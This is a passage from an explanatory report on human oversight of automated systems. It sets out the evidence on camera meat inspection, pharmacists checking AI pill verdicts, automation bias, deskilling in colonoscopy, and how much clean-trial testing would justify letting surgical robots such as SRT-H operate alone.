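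Results for other organs vary. *Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs* lists a sensitivity of 92.6% and specificity of 93.4% for inflammation around the heart, but only 77.3% and 86.4% for milk spots, the scars that parasites leave on the liver. At that specificity, a camera would wrongly flag about one healthy liver in seven.

In *Beyond human vision*, Alban, Lund and colleagues (2026) compared a camera system with official inspectors in checking pig carcasses for faeces. The study covered 16 working days at a Danish slaughterhouse.

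| What the machine looked for | Sample | Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased chickens (Chao and colleagues) | 43,878 birds | Veterinarian beside the line | 96% | 99.6% |
| Pneumonia in pigs (Hattab and colleagues) | 441 lungs | Veterinarian who looked at and felt the lungs | 85% | 96% |
| Pneumonia in lambs (*Cross-species AI*) | 229 lungs | Veterinarians viewing the same photographs | 87–88% | 88–91% |
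| Faeces on pigs (Alban and colleagues) | 69,215 carcasses | None; statistical estimate | 32% (inspectors 22%) | 97.9% (inspectors 99.3%) |

The Danish camera found more contamination than the inspectors did, but both missed most of it. The camera also raised more false alarms, about 21 per 1,000 clean carcasses compared with the inspectors' seven. In *Automated Detection of Chronic Pleurisy in Pigs*, a study of 85,413 carcasses, Olsen, Lund and colleagues (2026) found that cameras were also better than inspectors at detecting inflammation of the lining around the lungs. However, the cameras correctly identified about 98% of the carcasses without the condition, compared with nearly 100% for the inspectors.

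Neither study had a reliable record of which carcasses were really affected, so both teams used a latent class model, which estimates the accuracy of two imperfect tests from how often they agree. If a share *p* of carcasses is contaminated and the two tests make their errors independently, then

*share that both flag = p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂),*

where *Se* and *Sp* are each test's sensitivity and specificity. Similar equations give the shares that only one test flags. The amount of disease or contamination changes from day to day, while the model assumes that the accuracy of the tests does not. Several days of data therefore supply enough equations to estimate all the unknowns.

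If both tests tend to miss the same carcasses, such as those with very small smears, the model will overestimate both sensitivities. Treating the inspectors as always right would instead underestimate the camera's specificity, because real contamination that they missed and the camera detected would count as a false alarm. In an earlier analysis of the same camera system, *Cameras and AI to enhance the meat inspection process*, Lund, Dam and colleagues estimated its specificity at 97% with the model, but 93% with the inspectors as the reference. The camera's developer and a Danish farming and food industry body took part in this research, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

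An inspection system that performs well at one plant may not do so at another. *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods* notes that lighting, camera position and line speed affect performance, and calls for tests at several sites.

### How far inspectors disagree

Inspectors differ considerably in what they find, even when they examine the same animals. In *Evaluation of sensitivity and specificity of routine meat inspection*, Bonde, Toft and colleagues (2010) had regular inspectors and two veterinary researchers independently examine organs from 3,054 Danish pigs, and used a latent class model to analyse the results.

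| Type of disorder | Sensitivity of inspectors | Sensitivity of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 92% | 81% |
| Parasitic | 16% | 96% |
| Intestinal | 24% | 91% |
| Heart | 49% | 68% |

The researchers were more sensitive for three of the four types, but their specificity for intestinal disorders was only 76%, compared with at least 98% for the inspectors. Lack of time may explain part of the difference. *Development and test of a visual-only meat inspection system for heavy pigs* describes an Italian slaughterhouse where the line processed 380 pigs an hour, which left less than ten seconds for each inspection.

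Some conditions are also harder to classify than others. *Pig Abattoir Inspection Data* compares two British inspection schemes across 332 batches of pigs. The schemes' results correlated strongly for pneumonia but agreed only slightly for bitten tails and infection of the abdominal lining. *Can we use meat inspection data for animal health and welfare surveillance?* found that differences between slaughterhouses accounted for 8–20% of the variation in injuries and unspecific lesions, but less than 1% of the variation in some lung conditions. Some of this variation may come from how slaughterhouses handle pigs rather than how they inspect them. Clearer definitions may help, since *Meat inspection of pigs slaughtered in Norwegian abattoirs* suggests that precise definitions contributed to the lower variation in Norway.

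These disagreements affect cameras too, because developers usually train the software on images that people have labelled. A camera can apply one standard all day, but if the labellers often missed a condition, it may consistently miss that condition too.

### Inspection by video

In remote inspection, a veterinarian still makes the judgement but does so from another location, which could save a great deal of travel. In Sweden, inspecting 50,000 reindeer at 12 slaughterhouses took 60,000 km of driving in 2021, according to *Evaluating remote post-mortem veterinary meat inspections on pig carcasses* (Almqvist, Berg and colleagues, 2023).

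The study used 400 pig carcasses that assistants had held back for a closer look. One veterinarian examined each carcass in person while another inspected it by video, directing a technician who held the camera and handled the meat. Three to six months later, each veterinarian watched recordings of the 200 carcasses they had examined in person. This let the team compare the two methods without differences between the veterinarians affecting the comparison.

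Agreement was high for most findings, but it varied for the most important decision, whether to condemn the whole carcass. One veterinarian made the same decision in person and on video for 91% of carcasses and the other for only 72%, excluding carcasses they thought the assistants had wrongly held back. The second veterinarian had shorter recordings, averaging under five minutes compared with more than six and a half, and could not ask the technician for another view. Video may not explain all the disagreement, since people also change their minds. Nobody examined the same carcass twice in person, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from the video.

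Vets need to examine an injured animal on the farm before emergency slaughter. A smaller Danish trial, *Pilot study of online ante-mortem inspection for emergency slaughtered cattle in Denmark* (Poulsen, Alban and Dresling, 2025), tested inspection by video. Farmers showed 38 live cattle over a video link. One veterinarian considered the online assessment adequate in 95% of cases and another in 90%. The trial is too small to show how often video would miss a rare disease.

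### Why people re-examine the rejects

In Swedish pig inspection, assistants check every carcass, and a veterinarian re-examines the suspicious ones before deciding. A camera could take over the assistants' part, with a person still checking the carcasses it rejects.

To see why that check is useful, suppose a camera with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity inspects 100,000 birds, of which 0.1% are diseased.

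| | Diseased birds | Sound birds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera rejects | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Camera accepts | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 rejected birds are diseased, about one in 22. As with the prescription warnings, most alarms are false because real problems are rare. Without a second look, the plant would throw away almost 2,000 good birds. A person who re-examines the rejects can save most of the good birds by checking only about 2% of all birds.

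The person re-examines only the birds the machine rejects. The machine decides alone about every bird it accepts, so the five diseased birds it missed stay in the food supply. Re-examination can also increase the number of diseased birds released. If the person recognises 90% of the 95 diseased birds among the rejects, nine or ten go back on the line, and the total released rises from five to about 14.

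A random check of accepted birds would not help much either. If someone closely examined 1,000 of them, the chance that the sample would include even one of the five birds the camera missed would be only about 5%. The plant could instead make the camera stricter. If that raised sensitivity to 98% and lowered specificity to 95%, the camera would miss two birds instead of five but wrongly reject 4,995 instead of 1,998.

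Alternatively, people can keep inspecting every carcass and use the camera as an additional check. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pig carcass AI vision checker* does this by showing possible contamination to an operator on a monitor. On Alban and colleagues' estimates, the camera and inspectors together would find about 47% of contaminated carcasses if their misses were independent (1 − 0.684 × 0.780). If inspectors examined only the carcasses the camera flagged, they could find at most 32%. The gain depends on inspectors continuing to look carefully at carcasses the camera has passed, which is hard to sustain when nearly all are clean.

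## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all the patients interviewed expected their surgeon to be in the room while the robot worked and to step in if necessary. To prevent harm, the surgeon must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, take over, and act in time. A surgeon who managed each of these five steps 95% of the time, independently of the others, would prevent the harm only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

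### The time a rescue takes

Suppose a robot's scissors close on the wrong tube in half a second, and a pharmacy machine seals the wrong tablets in a bag five hours before the patient is due to take them. The times in the table are illustrative, but a quarter of a second is about as fast as an alert person can react to something they see.

| Step | Scissors on the wrong tube | Wrong tablets in a sealed bag |
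|---|---|---|
| The error begins | 0 s | 9:00 |
| Somebody notices | 0.25 s | 11:00, when a pharmacist checks the bag |
| They understand the problem and decide | 1 s | 11:02 |
| They stop the machine or remove the bag | 1.5 s | 11:03 |
| Harm occurs if nobody has intervened | 0.5 s | 14:00 |

The surgeon in this example is fully alert and still stops the scissors a second too late. The surgeon could realistically stop them only earlier, while they are moving towards the wrong tube, which may take several seconds. The pharmacist does other work for two hours and still has almost three hours to spare.

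Surgeons have a little more time to respond to bleeding. Those interviewed for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* said they have to do so within seconds. In *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions*, surgeons operating a robot remotely in four tests on pigs took an average of 8.9 seconds to press on the bleed after a kidney vein was punctured. Stitching the hole closed took about five more minutes. These surgeons already had the controls in their hands and presumably expected the bleeding, since the puncture was part of the test.

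To correct an autonomous robot's mistake, a supervising surgeon would first have to take control. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes time as the most crucial factor in this hand-over, but notes that researchers rarely test how well surgical systems handle it. The closest measurements come from automated driving. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), drivers needed about 8 seconds to take over with a standard method and 4.4 seconds with an interface that guided them by touch. Surgeons' times could be different, but the experiment suggests that the design of the controls can matter as much as the person's alertness.

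Sometimes the team also has to move the robot away from the patient. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* describes how, using statements an international expert panel agreed on. The surgeon announces the emergency and says which arms must come off. The team repeats the instruction and names any arm that is controlling the bleeding. If there is time for a controlled removal, they straighten the instruments, free them from the tissue and remove them before detaching the arms. An arm that is holding a bleeding vessel shut stays in place until someone has controlled the bleeding another way.

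### Watching for a rare failure

People supervising a reliable machine spend nearly all their time watching it work correctly. In the best-known experiment on this kind of watching, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people in 1948 to watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

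People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

A more reliable machine creates these conditions for its supervisor. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), which draws largely on aviation, describes research in which people missed a larger share of automation failures when the automation was more reliable. Researchers often call this complacency, though they disagree about the definition. People naturally check a machine less often when they find nothing wrong, but the word makes this sound like a character flaw.

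Checking filled prescriptions is similarly repetitive. An average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and pharmacists spend 30–48% of their time verifying medicines, according to figures cited in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Even so, about 1.5% of prescriptions contain a dispensing error.

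Experience may not make a supervisor intervene faster. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched mobile robots and stepped in when they thought a robot had failed. Novices responded to obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover. Waiting avoids needless interruptions if the robot usually recovers, as SRT-H did about six times per gallbladder. But a surgeon who had seen it recover that often might reasonably wait the next time too, and then act too late to prevent an injury.

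Keenan and colleagues report that experienced robotic surgeons can perform familiar movements without using all their working memory, which leaves them better able to detect and correct errors. That finding concerns surgeons who are operating, however, and a surgeon who only watches has much less to keep them engaged.

### Accepting wrong advice

Even a person who is paying attention may accept a machine's mistake. Automation bias can lead someone to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to act on an incorrect warning.

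Lester and colleagues tested for both errors in a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photographs of the pills in a bottle with a reference picture and accepted or rejected the bottle. They did this 100 times with an AI system's advice and 100 times without. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the AI classed the pills as a match, while the others also saw a chart of the AI's certainty. The team chose pictures that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79%, so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes.

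| Share of correct decisions | No AI | AI's verdict only | Verdict and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's certainty protects against its bad advice. The evidence is weak, because each pharmacist saw only two wrong drugs that the AI approved. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the rates of 76.7% and 83.3% represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. The harm from false rejections is better established, because that finding is based on 16 bottles per pharmacist.

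In the trial, pharmacists with no AI missed 18.8% of the wrong drugs. Those who saw only the AI's verdict missed 8.2% when it was right and 23.3% when it was wrong. At these rates, even imperfect advice would reduce missed errors overall unless the AI approved more than about 70% of the wrong drugs.

The effect was larger in an experiment on prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed for nine invented patients with correct warnings, incorrect warnings or none. In simple cases, correct warnings reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3% and incorrect warnings increased them by 33.3%. The students also accepted 52–66% of false warnings. Qualified doctors might do better, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which experience did not fully protect 27 radiologists from being misled. They rated about 80% of mammograms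 correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, but only 20–46% when it suggested a wrong one.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

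The pharmacists probably resisted bad advice better because they could compare the two pictures. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow has no reference picture, and so relies more on the machine's output. If that is right, automation bias should be a bigger problem in clinical verification than in checking that a bottle contains the right tablets.

Sánchez also describes a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. The evidence that relying on AI harms performance comes from single or weaker studies. It is good evidence that the harm can happen but weaker evidence of how often it does, so it doesn't show that people generally do worse with AI.

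### Alerts that people override

Clinicians also ignore good advice when it comes with too many false alarms. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Staff dismissed two warnings before the overdose in San Francisco.

To judge how well clinicians respond to warnings, a hospital needs to know how many of the warnings they overrode were correct. A high override rate alone does not show that clinicians are careless. If six in seven warnings are false, as in the earlier example of a prescription-checking model, a clinician who made no mistakes would override 86% of them.

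People can trust the same kind of alert too much at first and too little later. Medical students in an experiment accepted most false alerts, but they saw only a few invented cases and had little reason to distrust the system. Clinicians, who may have seen thousands of useless warnings, dismiss most alerts at work.

### Does the skill fade?

A supervisor who takes over from a machine also has to be able to do the job, as surgeons did when hip robots' software failed. The most discussed evidence that such skills might fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

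In a 2025 paper, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

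The study was observational, used existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over those months could have contributed. Zhou notes that the paper is unclear about how patients came to be examined without AI in the second period, and does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. There were also too few colonoscopies to analyse each doctor separately.

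The patients also differed between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment for such factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, the number of advanced adenomas (the most dangerous kind) per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

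If the fall was real, loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Doctors who used AI on some days may have looked less actively on days without it, partly expecting the software to mark things for them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part for them. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń's team replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should test whether the effect is real.

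A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
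|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was removed, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A modest loss is therefore still possible, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely.

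The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could be temporary. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and neither had a group without AI to show how doctors would have changed anyway. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team cites, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, but the doctors could have improved with practice in that time.

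These results come from doctors who still did the colonoscopies themselves and had help only with spotting growths. A surgeon whose robot did all the cutting would lose far more practice, so the results may understate the risk for surgery.

### The arithmetic of a second check

The value of a check depends on how many of the machine's errors the checker misses:

*errors that get through = machine's error rate × share of errors the checker misses.*

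Suppose a machine makes an error in one of every 1,000 packages. If the checker misses 10% of errors, one package in 10,000 leaves with an error. If the same checker comes to trust the machine and misses 60%, six in 10,000 do, even though the machine's error rate hasn't changed. That is still fewer than the ten in 10,000 that would leave with an error if nobody checked.

Making a machine more accurate can result in more errors getting through if people then check it less carefully. If a new model halves the error rate to one in 2,000 packages, but its reliability leads the checker to miss 60% of errors instead of 10%, three packages in 10,000 leave with an error, up from one. The machine's error rate would have to fall to one in 6,000 to match the original result with that checker.

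A second checker helps much less if the two rely on each other. If one package in 1,000 has an error and two people each miss 10% of errors independently, one package in 100,000 gets through with an error. If the second person assumes the first has looked properly, and misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, six in 100,000 get through.

In Lester and colleagues' trial, pharmacists working without AI also rejected 5.4% of correctly filled bottles. At that rate, a pharmacist checking 1,000 bottles with one error among them would set aside about 54 good bottles and have an 81% chance of catching the bad one. Pharmacists at work probably reject fewer good bottles but may also miss more bad ones, because they have less reason to be suspicious than those in the trial, where almost a quarter of the bottles were wrong.

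### What improves checking

A check works best when it uses information that the machine's error could not have affected, such as the bone landmark that reveals a registration error or the bedside scan that was missing in the Vanderbilt case. People can also supply independent information by forming their own judgement before they see the machine's, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came after their own first answer. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice at the start, because those who had already committed to an answer rarely changed it. Judging first makes people less likely to adopt the machine's mistakes, but it can also keep them from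 using its advice to correct their own.

Kim's team tested a version of this with 50 pharmacists. The AI alerted them only when its assessment differed from their decision. Pharmacists' trust fell particularly sharply when the AI challenged a correct decision. The paper reports trust rather than accuracy, so it cannot show which arrangement catches more errors.

A forced pause, such as a wait for approval before the scissors close, gives people time to catch a mistake. A pause can also interrupt a long routine. *The second “time-out”* proposes that teams stop partway through long robotic operations to review progress and consider changing technique or asking another surgeon for advice.

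Planting errors keeps checkers alert and makes it possible to measure how many they miss. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and telling the screener afterwards. A pharmacy could put wrongly filled bottles among the real ones, as long as someone removed every one before it could reach a patient. If checkers missed 10 of 100 planted bottles, the pharmacy could estimate a miss rate of 10%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 18%. Without such a test, the pharmacy would know how many errors its checkers caught but not how many they missed.

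Fewer false alarms should make people take warnings more seriously. In the earlier example, a model checking 1,000 orders raised 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones. If it flagged 2% of sound orders instead of 10%, it would raise about 20 false warnings, and nearly half of all warnings would be correct. A stricter threshold would usually also miss some real errors, so a hospital should remove the least useful alerts first. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* reports that prescribers complained of being distracted by excessive alerts, and notes that the evidence on how many alerts are best is weak.

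A robot could also alert a person when it is uncertain, so that nobody has to watch it continuously. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested this on a research version of the da Vinci robot that handled soft material. The person still needs time to take over.

Practising without the machine is the obvious way to avoid losing skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it, which would reveal a decline before an emergency did. For surgical teams, *When seconds matter* recommends simulating robot failures and agreeing rules for when to stop troubleshooting and finish another way. But patients may get worse care when doctors work without AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps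 in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it, so hospitals would do better to use simulation where it is realistic enough.

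## How much testing would justify letting a machine work alone

Removing a human check is safe only if the machine rarely makes the errors that the check would have caught. The gallbladder robot SRT-H completed all eight of its test runs, and a learned policy removed the appendix in three of four rabbits. These trials are too few to estimate reliably how often such a robot would fail in a thousand patients.

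### What a clean record shows

If a machine fails at a rate *f* and its trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

*(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small early studies of new treatments. When the number of trials, *n*, is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three.

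| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Even with eight successes out of eight, the robot could therefore fail in almost a third of operations. The row for 250 applies to Utah's prescription pilot, in which a doctor must approve renewals for only the first 250 patients. Even if all of those renewals were safe, up to 1.2% of later ones could be unsafe.

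A small trial can be enough when the harm is common. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients in a row take a protective treatment with it and keep their hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

Tests for rare harms are hard to pass, even for a good machine. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.28% would have only a 6% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. To show a rate below 0.3%, the team needs about 1,600 trials in total if the robot fails once, and about 2,100 if it fails twice.

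### Bile duct injuries in human surgery

The obvious standard for a robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct is how often surgeons injure the main bile duct. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies covering about 6.5 million gallbladder removals and found 18,259 injuries, a rate of 0.28%. Two of the larger studies reported very different rates, 0.09% in the UK and 1.46% in Sweden, at least partly because the UK study counted only injuries that needed reconstruction.

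*The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives separate injury rates for planned and emergency operations. The last column shows how many injury-free trials a robot would need for the upper bound on its injury rate to equal the surgeons' rate.

| Injury and type of operation | Surgeons' rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major injury, planned | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Major injury, emergency | 0.3% | About 1,000 |
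| Any injury, planned | 0.4% | About 750 |
| Any injury, emergency | 0.8% | About 370 |

Robots and surgeons also have to be compared on similar patients. According to *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, ordinary keyhole surgery injured the bile duct in 0.15% of low-risk patients and 0.33% of high-risk patients. A robot that operated only on low-risk patients could match the surgeons' overall injury rate and still injure more of them than surgeons would have.

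Research on teleoperated robots shows how much data it takes to establish how safe a machine is. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) covered gallbladder removals in about a million patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Injuries that needed surgical repair within a year occurred in 0.7% of robot-assisted operations and 0.2% of ordinary keyhole operations. A second analysis, designed to allow for unrecorded differences between the patients, found rates of 0.4% and 0.2%.

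Inexperience may explain much of the difference. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* estimates that surgeons would need 300 to 450 robot-assisted operations to match the injury rate of keyhole surgery, but 87% of the surgeons studied had done fewer than ten. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies of experienced surgeons found major injuries in only 0.0–0.1% of robot-assisted operations. The question is still open after more than a million operations, and it concerns robots that surgeons control throughout.

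A randomised trial would give a fairer comparison, but it would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in injuries from 0.3% to 0.6%.

### Seventeen steps in a row

A robot can perform each step reliably and still fail too often over a whole procedure. If the 17 tasks in SRT-H's part of the operation were independent, multiplying their success rates would give:

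| Success rate of each step | All 17 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.98% | 99.7% |

For the whole phase to fail 0.3% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,700 attempts. But not every failed step injures the patient. A robot that misses its grasp and tries again loses a few seconds. *SRT-H* argues for building robots that can recover from small mistakes, since no learned system avoids them all.

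Recovery helps only if the robot notices the mistake. Suppose each step fails 1% of the time, and the robot detects 90% of its failures and retries once with the same chance of success. The failure rate per step falls to

*0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.11%,*

and all 17 steps succeed about 98% of the time instead of 84%. Nearly all the remaining failures are ones the robot did not detect.

Steps are seldom independent in practice. An inflamed gallbladder makes every step harder, so failures cluster in certain patients. If each step succeeds 99.8% of the time in nine patients out of ten and 91.8% of the time in the tenth, the average is still 99%. The robot then completes the phase in 89% of all patients, up from 84% if the steps were independent, but it completes the phase in only 23% of the difficult patients.

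A procedure can also fail more often than multiplying the success rates of its steps would predict, because how one step goes can affect the next. If engineers test each step from a good starting position, they miss the cases where a slightly misplaced first clip leaves too little room for the second. Testing the procedure from start to finish avoids this problem.

### Why a thousand clean trials can mislead

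The upper bound is valid only if the test cases resemble the patients the robot will later treat. *The digital scalpel* describes programs that judge whether a surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to clip it. In one series, such a program agreed with experts in every case. But nearly all the evidence comes from planned operations at single hospitals on gallbladders with little inflammation. Most bile duct injuries occur when the gallbladder is inflamed and scarred. In Kalata and colleagues' study, 88% of patients who had keyhole surgery had an inflamed gallbladder.

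Suppose a robot injures 0.1% of easy patients and 3% of difficult ones. If it is tested on 1,000 easy patients, it has about a 37% chance of injuring none of them, which would suggest an injury rate below 0.3%. But if 30% of patients in ordinary use are difficult, the true rate is about 1%.

Unusual anatomy is a particular concern because the team that recorded SRT-H's training data left out about 10% of the organs for being unusual. Burns and colleagues cite a study in which patients with unusual bile ducts had about 17 times the odds of an injury, although the confidence interval ran from 3 to 84. SRT-H did cope with unfamiliar red dye that imitated blood. The dye changed how the tissue looked but did not keep flowing from a vessel as real bleeding does.

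A clean record also depends on how hard people looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and how long the follow-up lasted. Tests on tissue outside the body can't show complications that develop later, such as a bile leak a week after surgery.

Software updates weaken the evidence, because the earlier trials tested a different version. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an American society of surgeons, favours plans in which the manufacturer states in advance what an update may change and what tests it must pass. Replaying stored recordings is the cheapest such test, but the rabbit experiments showed that a policy can do better on recordings but worse when it controls the robot.

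Every copy of a program also has the same faults, whereas surgeons make different mistakes. If 500 hospitals install a faulty update overnight and each performs four operations the next day, the fault could affect 2,000 patients before anyone sees a pattern. (A correction can spread just as fast.)

For a similar reason, 1,000 operations at a few hospitals provide less information than 1,000 operations spread over many. A standard approximation is

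*effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),*

where *m* is the number of operations per hospital and *r* measures how alike the results within one hospital are, from 0 to 1. With 200 operations at each of five hospitals and *r* = 0.02, the 1,000 operations count as only about 200, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

Researchers who test surgical AI on video often overlook this kind of clustering. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled common mistakes with the help of 92 experts in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*. Frames from one operation are not independent tests, and treating them as such makes the results look more certain than they are. Averages can also hide failures. In one of their examples, a program that outlined instruments had a good average over all frames but did much worse in the two most important phases of the operation.

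An average over different kinds of harm can also hide a higher rate of severe harm. In Kalata and colleagues' main analysis, the overall complication rate was almost identical with and without a robot (20.5% and 20.6%), but severe bile duct injuries were about three times as common with one. A test of a machine that works alone should therefore have a separate limit for each severe harm.

### Moving to another hospital

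Surgical AI often becomes less accurate at a new hospital. *RobustSurg* (2025) attributes this to differences in patients, instruments, camera makers, lighting and surgeons' experience. The evidence so far comes mostly from programs that analyse video.

EndoDigest, which finds the part of a gallbladder video where the surgeon has exposed the anatomy, succeeded in 91% of videos from the original dataset but only 64–79% of videos from other centres, according to *Preserving privacy in surgical video analysis using a deep learning classifier*. The paper's own program has a much easier task, recognising when the camera is outside the patient's body. It still lost up to 6.7 percentage points on a combined measure of misses and false alarms, though its developers think it generalised well. *CPKD* (2025), a program that identifies the phase of an endoscopic operation, also did worse on 95 videos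 from two outside centres, where doctors used different tools.

Training on more varied data may reduce these losses, but a hospital can't assume that a robot tested elsewhere will work equally well with its own cameras and patients. A drop from 91% to 70% is a nuisance when a program only labels video, but if a robot relied on that program to decide where to cut, the errors could injure patients.

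An AI's accuracy can also decline at a hospital where it once worked well, as patients, equipment and medical practice change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that tracked such a decline in four models over two and a half years. A hospital therefore needs to keep testing the AI after installing it.

### From the bench to routine use

Developers can limit the risk by testing in stages and giving the machine more freedom only as the evidence grows. Surgery has a framework for this called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study), first published in 2009. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains that the testing pathway for drugs fits surgery poorly because results depend on the surgeon's skill, developers keep changing the device during early use, and patients and surgeons may refuse to have treatments assigned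 at random. *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and Khan, 2024) adapts IDEAL to robots.

A path for a robot that is meant to work alone could look like this, with the closest IDEAL stage for each step:

| Step | What happens | IDEAL stage | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | The robot works in simulators and on tissue outside the body | 0 | Effects of bleeding and breathing |
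| Animals | It operates on living animals | 0 | Human anatomy and disease |
| Silent running | It makes decisions from live images of patients, but a surgeon does the operation | Between 0 and 1 | Effects of its own movements |
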